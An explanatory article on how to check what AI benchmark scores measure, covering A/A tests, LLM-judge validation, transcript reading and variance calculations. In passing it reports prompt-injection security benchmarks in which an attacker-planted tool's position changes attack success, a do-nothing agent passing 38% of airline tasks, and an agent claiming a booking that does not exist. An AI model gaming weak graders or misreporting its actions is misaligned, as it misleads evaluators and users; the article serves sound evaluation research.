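# A/A Tests, Agreement with Human Raters and Transcript Reading: Checking What a Benchmark Score Measures

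## What goes into a benchmark score, and what each check can see

A benchmark for an AI system is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for deciding whether an attempt at a task succeeded. The score is usually the share of tasks that the system passes. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers, buyers and governments use them to compare systems. But the score also depends on luck, the grading and the software that runs the tasks. Evaluators can use three checks to tell these influences apart. In an A/A test, they run the same system twice with nothing changed and see how far the two scores differ. They can also ask people to grade a sample of the attempts and compare those grades with the automated grader's. Finally, they can read the transcripts, which record what the system did on each task.

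### From instruction to score

τ-bench Airline is a set of 50 customer-service tasks from the company Sierra. In one of them a customer asks to cancel a flight and get the fare back. The ticket is non-refundable, so the right response is to look up the booking and decline.

A language model on its own can only take in text and produce text. The *scaffold*, the set of prompts, tools and control loop around the model, turns it into an agent. For the airline task, the scaffold gives the model the company's policy document, a list of tools for looking up and changing bookings, and a message from the customer, who is played by a second language model. The model writes a request to look up the booking, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next step. The loop continues until the agent ends it or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The *evaluation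 harness* is the software and machines that set up the database, run the agent, record it and pass the result to a *grader*.

τ-bench's grader is ordinary code. It compares the final database with the state it ought to be in and, on some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies. Other benchmarks use unit tests, people, or an *LLM judge*, which is a language model that does the grading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out the trade: code is fast and repeatable but rejects valid answers in an unexpected form, models cope with open-ended work but vary from one reading to the next, and people are slow and expensive but provide the standard for calibrating the other two.

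The *transcript* is the full record of one attempt. According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), it includes the instructions, the model's replies and reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. The transcript can differ from the outcome. For example, an agent may tell the customer that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

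*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature uses "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms, and some authors write "harness" when they mean only the scaffold. The parts themselves can also overlap. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates model, scaffold and evaluation harness much as above, but points out that benchmarks often come with their own scaffolding. The distinction is still useful because the scaffold is deployed with the agent, while the evaluation harness is used only for testing.

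### Saying what the system under test is

Whether part of a score counts as error depends on what the score is meant to describe. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token budget, a cap on how much text an agent may process, that cuts off an agent in the middle of a simulated cyberattack. The cap is a source of error if the benchmark is meant to measure general capacity for such attacks. If it is meant to measure this model with this scaffold on this budget, the cap is part of what is being measured, and the only open question is whether the result carries over to other settings.

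The scaffold raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, on the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The model scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The scores of six leading models, all using the standardised scaffold, spanned only 4.9 points. The scaffold comparison covers one model and one pair of scaffolds, so it shows that the effect can be large but is weak evidence of its usual size.

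Hardy and colleagues made the more systematic estimate, from 30,859 attempts across 22 benchmarks. Their measure of reliability is a ratio of variances:

reliability = σ²(object) / (σ²(object) + σ²(error))

Here σ²(object) is the variance among the things one wants to rank, and σ²(error) is the variance from everything else that could change their order. When the objects were complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, reliability lay between 0.935 and 0.994. When the objects were the models alone, it fell to between 0.148 and 0.841 on the same kind of data. It fell because an advantage that a model gets from a particular scaffold counts toward σ²(object) when ranking systems but toward σ²(error) when ranking models. Adding tasks barely helps because it doesn't add scaffolds. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097.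 The estimates for models are based on limited data, since nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each.

Small experiments on scaffolds need as much caution as any other small experiment. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's average reward by up to 0.267 and changed how the models ranked. But each cell had only 15 tasks, so a change of 0.267 is equivalent to four tasks.

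Which system to test depends on the decision. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the leading commercial products for finding out what the most capable systems can do. A team choosing what to deploy should test the agent it would deploy. Readers of published scores often cannot tell which kind of system was tested. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on the same benchmark differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with the documents, they still did not know which to cite. They then scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described what was run. Eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, far below the 0.66 average for four older, non-agent benchmarks, though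 a single auditor did the scoring in one pass.

### Reliability and validity

A score is *reliable* if the same system gets about the same score when it takes the test again. It is *valid* if it reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), random error reduces reliability by making repeated measurements disagree, while systematic error reduces validity by shifting every measurement in the same direction, which doesn't make them disagree.

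The airline task shows that a score can be perfectly reliable yet worthless as a measure of customer service. The task's correct outcome is an unchanged database, and it requires no particular text in the reply, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that such an agent scores 38% on τ-bench Airline, passing 19 of the 50 tasks. Because it passes the same tasks every time, its score is the same whether it must pass at least once in *k* attempts or on all *k*, for any *k*.

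Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, put the distinction into an equation. The result on task *i* is a sum:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The first term, θᵢ, is the system's true performance on the task. The next three are the systematic effects of the wording xᵢ, the model's settings h, and the context c, such as the system prompt. The last, εᵢ, is random. Averaging over many repeats drives εᵢ towards zero but doesn't change the middle terms, since each repeat uses the same wording, settings and context. To measure the wording effect, Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models eight sets of questions in the original phrasing and in many rephrasings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and question set, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the rephrasings. The differences were as large as 15 percentage points and had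 no consistent direction.

### A four-point gain

Suppose a team has built an agent and tests two versions of it on a benchmark of 400 tasks. The system under test is the whole agent, model and scaffold together. Each version attempts every task once, and an LLM judge marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The old version passes 240 tasks (60%), and the new version passes 256 (64%). The team wants to know whether this 16-task difference means the new version is better.

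It may be better. That is the explanation the team hopes for, and the other three have to be set against it.

One is chance. According to Anthropic's guide, each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, so a model can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. The old version would probably not score exactly 240 again, and a different, equally good set of 400 tasks would have given both versions different totals. Even with the randomness in the model's choice of words at its lowest setting, outputs still vary, partly because of how the provider's computers batch requests together.

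Grader error can also create a difference between two versions' scores. Suppose both versions solve 240 of 400 tasks, but the new one writes up its failures more persuasively. If the judge passes one in ten of the new version's 160 failures and catches all of the old version's, the old version scores 240 and the new one 256. If the judge were equally lenient towards both, each would score 256. Both scores would then be too high by 16, but the comparison would be unaffected, because grader error changes the *difference* only when it falls unevenly. Chehbouni and colleagues found that research on LLM judges had mostly examined whether they are consistent, and much less whether they are right.

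The remaining possibility is a *harness artefact*, a part of the score that comes from the test setup. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an example. Engineers ran the same Claude model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources. Under the strictest setting, the system killed any container that exceeded its specified memory, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. At three times the specified resources, the errors fell to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than noise could explain, since most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could use approaches that need a lot of memory. With no cap, the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest setting.

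So the extra memory first fixed the test and then changed what the test measured. Whether the later gain is an artefact depends, again, on what the score is meant to describe. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used the same method to reset the resources for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than its predecessor. Anthropic advises distrusting leaderboard gaps of under 3 points unless the two configurations are documented and matched. The team's four-point gap is above that threshold but within the 6-point spread, so it could be due to the machines if the two versions ran on very different ones.

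### Which check detects what

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to run several trials per task, validate LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample, keep full logs and read transcripts. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance deals mainly with simpler tests than agent benchmarks, though it considers many of the practices applicable to agents too. None of these practices can replace another, because each misses something.

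| Source of the difference | A/A test | Grader against human raters | Reading transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Measures its size | Misses it | Misses it |
| Grader error | Detects inconsistency, misses constant bias | Detects it, if the raters are sound | Detects individual cases |
| Harness artefact | Detects it only if it strikes identical arms differently | Mostly misses it | Detects it if it leaves a trace |
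| Ability | Absent by design | Not measured | Partial evidence: how the agent passed or failed |

The harness row needs the most care. In an A/A test, both arms run under the same memory limit, so it lowers both scores by about the same amount and the difference between them doesn't reveal its effect. The test would detect a fault that treats identical arms unequally, such as the second arm always running on busier machines. Comparing the grader with human raters doesn't reveal the memory limit's effect either. If the system kills an attempt halfway, the raters will correctly agree with the grader that it failed, so agreement will be high.

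A transcript of that attempt would probably contain the error message. Other artefacts don't show up in any single transcript. Epoch AI found one provider that never received the setting for how much reasoning an open model should do, so the model performed identically at all three levels. Each transcript would have looked ordinary on its own, and only deliberately changing the setting exposed the fault.

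Chance is hard to find in transcripts for a different reason. The team has only one transcript per version for each of its 400 tasks. A reader can often work out why the old version failed task 212, but one transcript doesn't show how often that version would fail the task if it tried again.

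## Running an A/A test on a benchmark

The A/A test comes from experiments on websites. In an A/B test, a company shows the old page layout to a random half of its visitors and a new one to the rest, then compares sales between the two groups, or *arms*. In an A/A test, it still splits visitors at random but shows both arms the old layout. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, say this can be used to measure how much a metric varies on its own and to check the system that assigns visitors and records what they do. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *The A/A Test*, these tests often fail in practice, and the failures expose bugs and wrong assumptions.

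### Why the p-values should be uniform

An A/B test usually produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect (the *null hypothesis*). In an ordinary experiment nobody knows whether the null hypothesis is true, but in an A/A test the experimenter has made it true by giving both arms the same thing. Over many A/A tests, the p-values should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% below 0.05, 20% below 0.2, and half below 0.5. If too many are small, the system raises false alarms, and if too few are, it will probably miss real changes.

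Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes how the company's experimentation team checks that A/A tests produce evenly spread p-values, without running hundreds of live tests. The platform assigns users to arms with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a user's ID and a starting number, the seed, into a random-looking value. Applying the function to stored logs with a new seed splits the users differently, which creates a new A/A test. The team simulated 200 of these tests for a metric and used the Anderson–Darling test to judge whether the p-values departed from an even spread. For one healthy metric, 9 of the 200 p-values fell below 0.05, close to the expected 10.

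For another metric, all 200 p-values were close to 0.32. A logging error had duplicated one user's clicks more than a million times, while most users had between 1 and 10. Suppose this user has M clicks and each arm has n users. The user raises the average of their arm by about M/n. The standard error of the difference between arms is also about M/n, because the same user dominates the variance. The difference is therefore always about one standard error, and a normally distributed quantity is at least that far from its mean 32% of the time. Counting false alarms would not have revealed the problem, because this metric never produced one. But the same user was in every real A/B test that week and could have hidden a real effect. Microsoft caps such values, for example at 50 clicks.

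A third metric counted something that only 15 users had done. Fifteen people can split between two groups in only eight ways, from 15–0 to 8–7, so the 200 simulations produced eight different p-values. The team advises against relying on such a metric at all. Across about a dozen Microsoft products, 10 to 15% of a typical product's metrics failed the uniformity check, and for some products 30% failed.

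### What changes when both arms face the same tasks

In an A/A test on a benchmark, both arms attempt the same tasks, so the difference between their scores comes from *run-to-run noise*, the variation in the score when one system repeats the same tasks. It doesn't include *task-sampling noise*, the variation that would come from drawing a different, equally good set of tasks. In an A/A test on a website, the two arms contain different people, so the difference also depends on which people happen to be assigned to each arm.

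Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance. For a system's result A on task x, with ε standing for the randomness of one attempt:

Varₓ,ε[A] = Varₓ[E_ε[A]] + Eₓ[Var_ε[A]]

The first term on the right is large when the system does much better on some tasks than on others. The second is large when it gets different results on the same task. For the difference between two runs of the same system, the first term is exactly zero, because the expected result on each task is the same in both runs. The second term is twice what it was for a single run.

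In one of Wang's examples, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. An A/A test of either model would show no noise. But a new set of 100 questions would typically move a model's total by about 5, so a lead of 2 is no evidence that one model is better.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, can make the two runs in an A/A test agree more closely without making a comparison more reliable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance of a single result is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the model's own randomness. At temperature zero, the model always gives its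 more likely answer, and the full 1/4 comes from differences between questions. Two runs would then agree perfectly, but the score would be just as uncertain as a measure of the underlying skill. Wang found a similar pattern on the coding benchmark CRUXEval, where most of the noise came from run-to-run variation at temperature 0.8 and from the sampling of tasks at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

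### Three levels of repetition

A team that repeats every part of the test at once can't tell which part caused a change in the score. It is easier to start with the grader, the last step, and work backwards.

At the first level, the team keeps the outputs of one run and grades them again. A grader made of ordinary code should return the same verdicts, so any change points to a fault, such as a unit test that depends on timing. With an LLM judge, the changes measure the judge's own inconsistency. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on building a Tamil-language model, describes a judge that graded the same 100 items four times at temperature zero and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. The last three totals were close, but 18 items received mixed verdicts across those passes. The project also had two grading passes in which the judge used up its output limit on 21 long items without reaching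 a verdict. A script that counts missing verdicts as failures would report a lower score as a result.

At the second level, the team runs the same agent again on the same machines at about the same time. Any variation beyond the first level comes from the agent and from whatever it interacts with, such as a simulated customer. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) separated these levels in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. Coding agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, and the finished program was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked late flights above punctual ones. When they retrained and rescored a finished program, its score stayed within about 0.0002 of the original. Scores from identical agent runs had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, about fifty times as large. Almost all the noise therefore came from the agents producing different programs.

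An A/A test should hold fixed exactly what the real comparison holds fixed. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied Agent Security Bench, whose 400 cases each give an agent a job and add a tool planted by an attacker. The score is the share of attacks that succeed. When the seed that Python uses for hashing was fixed, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, produced the same 400 verdicts every time on the same server. Between two runs with different seeds, 59 verdicts changed. The benchmark's code kept the tool names in a structure whose order depends on the seed, so the attacker's tool came first in some runs and last in others. The benchmark doesn't fix the seed, so two ordinary runs would normally have different ones. An A/A test with the seed fixed would show no changed verdicts and would understate the noise in every comparison made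 without fixing it.

At the third level, the team repeats the run on a different day, cluster or provider. If the score varies more than it did at the second level, the likely cause is the way the model is served or the machines that run the tasks. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly in heavy traffic, though they didn't measure the effect. Epoch AI considers bugs and instabilities at model providers the biggest source of evaluation errors.

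Differences in how servers run a model can change benchmark results even when every documented setting matches. On InjecAgent, another security benchmark, Bounite and Iklassov ran the same model on two server instances with identical settings, and 116 of the 397 verdicts differed. Each instance reproduced its own verdicts exactly, so a second-level test would have found no noise. One instance had compiled its computations afresh, while the other had loaded them from a cache, and they probably rounded numbers slightly differently as a result. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word.

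### Keeping the arms alike

Third-level variation can look like a difference between agents if the arms run at different times. If the team runs the old agent on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a slow provider on Tuesday hurts only the new agent. Web experimenters avoid this by running both arms concurrently, which Kohavi and Longbotham recommend because so many outside influences change over time. On a benchmark, the team can interleave the arms so that both attempt task 1 before either attempts task 2, with a coin toss deciding which goes first. The arms should also share a pool of machines.

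Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every combination of agent and model, so a slow machine couldn't bias the comparison. Their later test of a larger model was less protected, because they ran it a day after the smaller model, on other machines of the same type, and compared it with the stored results. Anything that changed at the provider overnight would have counted for or against the larger model. Every comparison with a stored baseline has this weakness, and a third-level repeat gives an idea of its size.

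The team should also run the A/A results through the same analysis script that it will use for the real comparison, unchanged. Suppose the script drops crashed attempts from the first arm but counts them as failures in the second. This bug would make the new agent look worse in a real comparison, but in an A/A test it would create a gap between two identical agents, so the team would know that something was wrong. A script written just for the A/A test, or data tidied by hand, would hide the bug.

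Stored runs, like Microsoft's logs, can supply many A/A tests without any new runs. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) describes a benchmark for methods that repair faulty tool descriptions. The benchmark scores each method mainly by how many tool calls an agent needs after the repair, with a large penalty for wrong answers. Each evaluation included a baseline with the original description, so Huang pooled the stored baseline passes and compared separate groups of them. By convention, a score at least 10% lower counts as a win. On one of the two models tested, 11.9% of the comparisons met that threshold even though the descriptions were identical. The 188,538 comparisons came from only 320 passes, so they overlap heavily and contain far less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

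Huang first tried a shortcut, measuring noise only on tools whose descriptions no repair method had changed. On the other model, this gave no false wins, while the direct method gave 9.2%. The repair methods tended to edit the tools that caused trouble, so the remaining tools were less noisy. A team that picks stable-looking tasks for its A/A test would underestimate noise in the same way.

### The old agent against itself

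The team with the 400-task benchmark now runs its old agent a second time. The agent passed 240 tasks in the first run and passes 249 in the second, a rise of 2.25 percentage points with no change to the agent. It passed 200 tasks both times and failed 111 both times. The other 89 are *flipped tasks*, of which 49 went from fail to pass and 40 from pass to fail.

The paired sign test uses only the flipped tasks. If the two arms are equally good, each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. With F flips, the number of gains has variance F/4. Gains minus losses is twice the number of gains minus F, so its variance is F. Dividing the observed difference by its standard deviation gives

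z = (gains − losses) / √(gains + losses)

A value above 1.96 or below -1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Wang shows that this test gives essentially the same answer as the paired bootstrap, a common method that redraws the tasks at random many times.

| Comparison | Gained | Lost | Flipped | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, second run against first | 49 | 40 | 89 | 9 | 0.95 |
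| New agent against old agent's first run | 56 | 40 | 96 | 16 | 1.63 |

The old agent's z of 0.95 gives a p-value of about 0.34, which is unremarkable for two identical arms. The new agent's z of 1.63 gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, a gap of at least 16 tasks would appear about one time in ten. The new version may well be better, but the team can't yet rule out chance.

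If the team compared only the two averages, as though the agents had attempted different tasks, the standard error would be 3.4 points and z would be 1.17. Comparing the agents task by task lowers the standard error to about 2.4 points. Miller recommends this paired calculation wherever two systems have attempted the same questions, because systems tend to do badly on the same questions and pairing removes this shared variation.

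The 89 flips are a better measure of the noise than the difference of 9. The difference is a single draw from a distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of √89, or about 9.4 tasks. It could easily have been zero, and a team looking only at the totals would then have seen no noise. This happened in one of Bounite and Iklassov's comparisons, where the model Gemma-3-27B scored 8.2% in both runs although 7% of its verdicts had changed. The number of flips is much steadier relative to its size because it adds up 400 separate results, and its standard deviation here is at most about 8. The team would need more than 200 pairs of runs to estimate the variance equally well from differences between totals.

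The flips also give the noise in a single score. Bounite and Iklassov derive the formula

standard deviation of a score = √(share of tasks flipped / (2 × number of tasks))

For the old agent, the share is 89/400, so the standard deviation is about 1.7 points for one run's score and about 2.4 points for the difference between two runs' scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

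In the second row of the table, the new agent differs from the old one on 96 tasks, hardly more than the 89 on which two runs of the old agent differ. If the new agent is about as erratic as the old one, most of those 96 flips are run-to-run noise and would change if the team ran the comparison again.

All of this assumes that tasks vary independently of one another. The Python seed breaks that assumption, because a single seed sets the tool order in all 400 cases and can push many verdicts in the same direction. Across seven models, Bounite and Iklassov found that the variance of the score was 1.7 times the variance predicted from the flips. With that much extra variance, a sign test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time would raise them about 13% of the time. When they gave each case its own random order, the ratio fell to 0.9. Detecting this problem takes many A/A tests, because the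 flips in any single test look normal, but too many of the p-values across tests will be small.

### What a clean result leaves open

A z of 0.95 doesn't show that the setup treats both arms alike. With 89 flips, the gap must reach 19 tasks, or almost 5 points, to be significant. If a fault gave the second arm a 3-point advantage, a single A/A test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Showing that any such advantage is smaller than a stated size requires an equivalence test. A single significant A/A result may be bad luck, since one in twenty should be significant even with a healthy setup, so it is sensible to repeat the test before searching for a bug. But if the old agent had gained 70 tasks and lost 19, z would be 5.4, and luck would be a very poor explanation.

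A perfect result can also come from a test that measures nothing. If the team's judge passed every attempt, both runs would score 400 out of 400 with no flips. The same would happen if the harness never reached the model. In Bounite and Iklassov's study, two models rejected the format in which the benchmark sent its instructions. Every request failed in four runs, two per model, and the benchmark recorded each failure as an unsuccessful attack, so all four runs reported an attack success rate of 0%. A low score is good on this benchmark, so two models that had never received a request appeared perfectly secure, and their runs agreed perfectly. A positive control, a condition with a known difference, would expose such a test.

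Like the memory limit on Terminal-Bench, a fixed tool order affects both arms equally. When Bounite and Iklassov sorted the tool list alphabetically, 193 of the 400 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded. When they reversed the order, 118 succeeded, a difference of 18.8 percentage points. The attackers' tools all had names beginning with a capital letter, which computers sort ahead of lower-case names, so the sorted list put the attacker's tool first. An A/A test that repeated either version would come out clean and give no sign that the order mattered.

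A fault that cancels out between two identical agents may still distort a comparison between different ones. Llama-3.1-8B and another small model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, were 0.4 points apart with the reversed list, but Llama-3.1-8B looked 12.6 points more vulnerable with the sorted list because it was more inclined to call whichever tool came first.

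## How much scores move when nothing has changed, and how many runs are needed

Two runs of the team's old agent received different verdicts on 89 of the 400 tasks. With that much noise, the new agent's 16-task gain could have been due to chance. Running both versions several more times and averaging the results would reduce run-to-run noise but not task-sampling noise, so how much it helps depends on how much of each there is.

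### What repeated runs can average out

Suppose a system attempts each of n tasks K times, and its score is the average over all attempts. In Miller's framework, the variance of that score is

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]/K) / n

Here x is the system's success rate on a task, and Var(x) is the task-sampling part of the variance. The run-to-run part is E[σᵢ²], the average variance of a single attempt at a task. K divides only the run-to-run part, while adding tasks shrinks both. In Miller's true-or-false example, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6, so making two attempts at every task instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

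The formula for the gap between two systems has the same form. It uses the difference between their success rates on each task instead of x, and this difference is small when the same tasks are hard for both. Its run-to-run part is the sum of the run-to-run parts for the two systems.

The team can estimate all of this from counts it already has. At a pass rate of 60%, a single pass-or-fail result has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The 89 flips put the run-to-run part at 89/800, or 0.11, which leaves 0.13 for differences between tasks. For the gap between the versions, the 96 tasks on which they differed give a total of about 0.24. Run-to-run noise accounts for 89/400, or 0.22, of that, so less than 0.02 is left for differences between tasks. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

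| | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent's score | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Gap between the two versions | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The 0.6 is rough because it depends on the small difference between 96 and 89 flips, and either count could easily have been 8 higher or lower. Still, extra runs clearly help a lot when a team is comparing two similar agents, but little when it wants to know how good one agent is.

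A common mistake is to treat the 2,000 attempts from five runs as 2,000 separate tasks. For the old agent's score, that would give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 1.9. Miller averages the attempts at each task first, then calculates the standard error from the 400 averages. The standard error can also come out too small when related tasks are treated as independent. In the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, many questions share a passage, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

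### How large the noise is

Wang calculated what a comparison can detect on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
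| Paired and averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Comparing models on the same tasks removes most of the task-sampling noise, and averaging over repeated runs removes most of the run-to-run noise. Each method leaves the other kind of noise in place, so an 8-point gap could still be due to chance if only one is used. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave unpaired confidence intervals of around ±7 points on HumanEval. By that method, two models had to score about 10 points apart before the difference could be distinguished from noise.

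Run-to-run noise is usually larger than task-sampling noise in paired comparisons. Wang had about 1,000 answers per question for MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that the standard error from run-to-run noise was about twice the standard error from task sampling. It was about six times as large for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between those two models had a z-score of 1.7 with one attempt per task, and 3.5 when Wang averaged each model's results over five successive stages of training.

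Wang also found that the total noise can be predicted from pass rates. For two systems with pass rates near p, the variance of the difference on one task is about p(1 − p). This follows if success rates across tasks have a particular U-shaped distribution, in which a system nearly always passes or nearly always fails many of the tasks. Under the same distribution, two runs of one system should differ on a share p(1 − p) of the tasks. For the team's old agent, that would be 0.24 × 400, or 96 flips, and the team counted 89. Readers can use the variance formula to judge a published gap without seeing repeated runs. The formula is less accurate for multiple-choice tests on which models score near chance, and Wang checked it only on benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong.

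For agents, the largest set of repeated runs comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The researchers tested three open models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, each with two scaffolds at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 transcripts. The gap between the best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

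Those ranges are wider than the typical difference between two runs, because the range of ten results is usually about three standard deviations. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Wang's rule, applied to the 12 pass rates, predicts standard deviations between 1.2 and 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about 1.7 points, which is still enough to produce many of the 2- or 3-point improvements that papers report from single runs.

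The noise comes from tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A task with success rate u adds u(1 − u) to the run-to-run variance. This contribution is zero for a task that always passes and largest at u = 0.5. Devstral-2 with the simpler scaffold passed 63.5% of attempts. Over five attempts, it passed 49.1% of tasks every time and 76.2% at least once, so 27% of the tasks had mixed results. For DeepSWE-preview with the other scaffold, the share was 37%. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows the same pattern in five runs of one mid-range model on 32 test cases. Fifteen cases passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 varied. The overall index, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 because ups and downs on different cases largely cancelled out.

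### Why temperature zero does not remove it

Two runs of the same model can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The computer rounds as it adds long lists of numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware, how the server splits up the work, and how many other requests it is handling at the time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

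In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, lowering the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between runs but didn't prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56, and both positions are within the first 1% of a typical transcript. The standard deviation of the scores didn't fall for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and it rose for four. The rises may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

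In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one planned to search for the relevant class, and the other planned to check the source code. The first run searched a single file whose location the model had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. The difference in wording may not have decided the outcome, since the runs could have diverged at many later points. Early differences in wording also occur in nearly all runs, yet most tasks still end the same way each time.

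Setting the temperature to zero can also change the ability being measured. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2's barely changed with the same scaffold. A team that tests its agent at one temperature and deploys it at another may get a precise score that doesn't apply to the deployed agent.

### Ranking agents from a few runs

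Many evaluations now report three runs. To test how far three runs can be trusted, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran three agents with each of two models on a flight-delay task, making 52 runs of each of the six pairings. The pairings' average scores spanned 0.0095 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than the 0.0107 by which identical runs of a single pairing typically varied. The researchers then compared every possible set of three runs from one pairing with every set of three from another pairing that used the same model. The pairing with the lower long-run average came out ahead in 28 to 44% of these comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

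They estimate that reliably separating the most different agents on a given model would take between 39 and 113 runs of each agent. They chose which agents to compare after seeing the data, which probably makes the gaps look larger than they are, so the true requirement may be higher. The benchmark could detect the larger effect of switching all three agents to a bigger model, which raised the average score by 0.0091, about seven standard errors. But with a single run of each model, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

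This experiment used only one task, so even 52 runs can't show how the agents would compare on others. When the researchers rescored the finished programs on flights from the following year, the bigger model's lead shrank from 0.0091 to 0.0027, and the spread between the six pairings shrank from 0.0095 to 0.0021. The extra runs had given precise averages for one year's flights, but much of the measured difference was specific to that year.

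A few runs are more useful when the systems' scores are far apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, reports three rounds of results for eight agents. The agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The top two and the last-placed agent kept their positions in every round. The third and fourth swapped places, and the fifth to seventh, whose averages were within 3 points of one another, also changed order. The published score uses each task's median run instead of the average. Hy3, the last-placed agent, has a published score of 9.8%, although it scored at least 11.1% in every round. On a pass-or-fail task, an agent that succeeds once in three attempts adds a third of a point to an average and nothing to a median, so the median isn't a safe way to summarise unreliable agents.

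What counts as a run depends on what is being compared. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studies methods that automatically revise an agent to improve it. Applying the same method twice can produce agents of different quality, so retesting one finished agent misses much of the noise. Each repeat has to start from the original agent. The median improvement reported in nine papers on such methods was 3.4 points. Detecting that gap would take 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A quarter of the reported improvements were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a 1.2-point gap on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs per method.

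### Picking the best of several runs

If noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, a single score is equally likely to be too high or too low. But when someone reports only the highest of several scores, that score is more likely to be too high.

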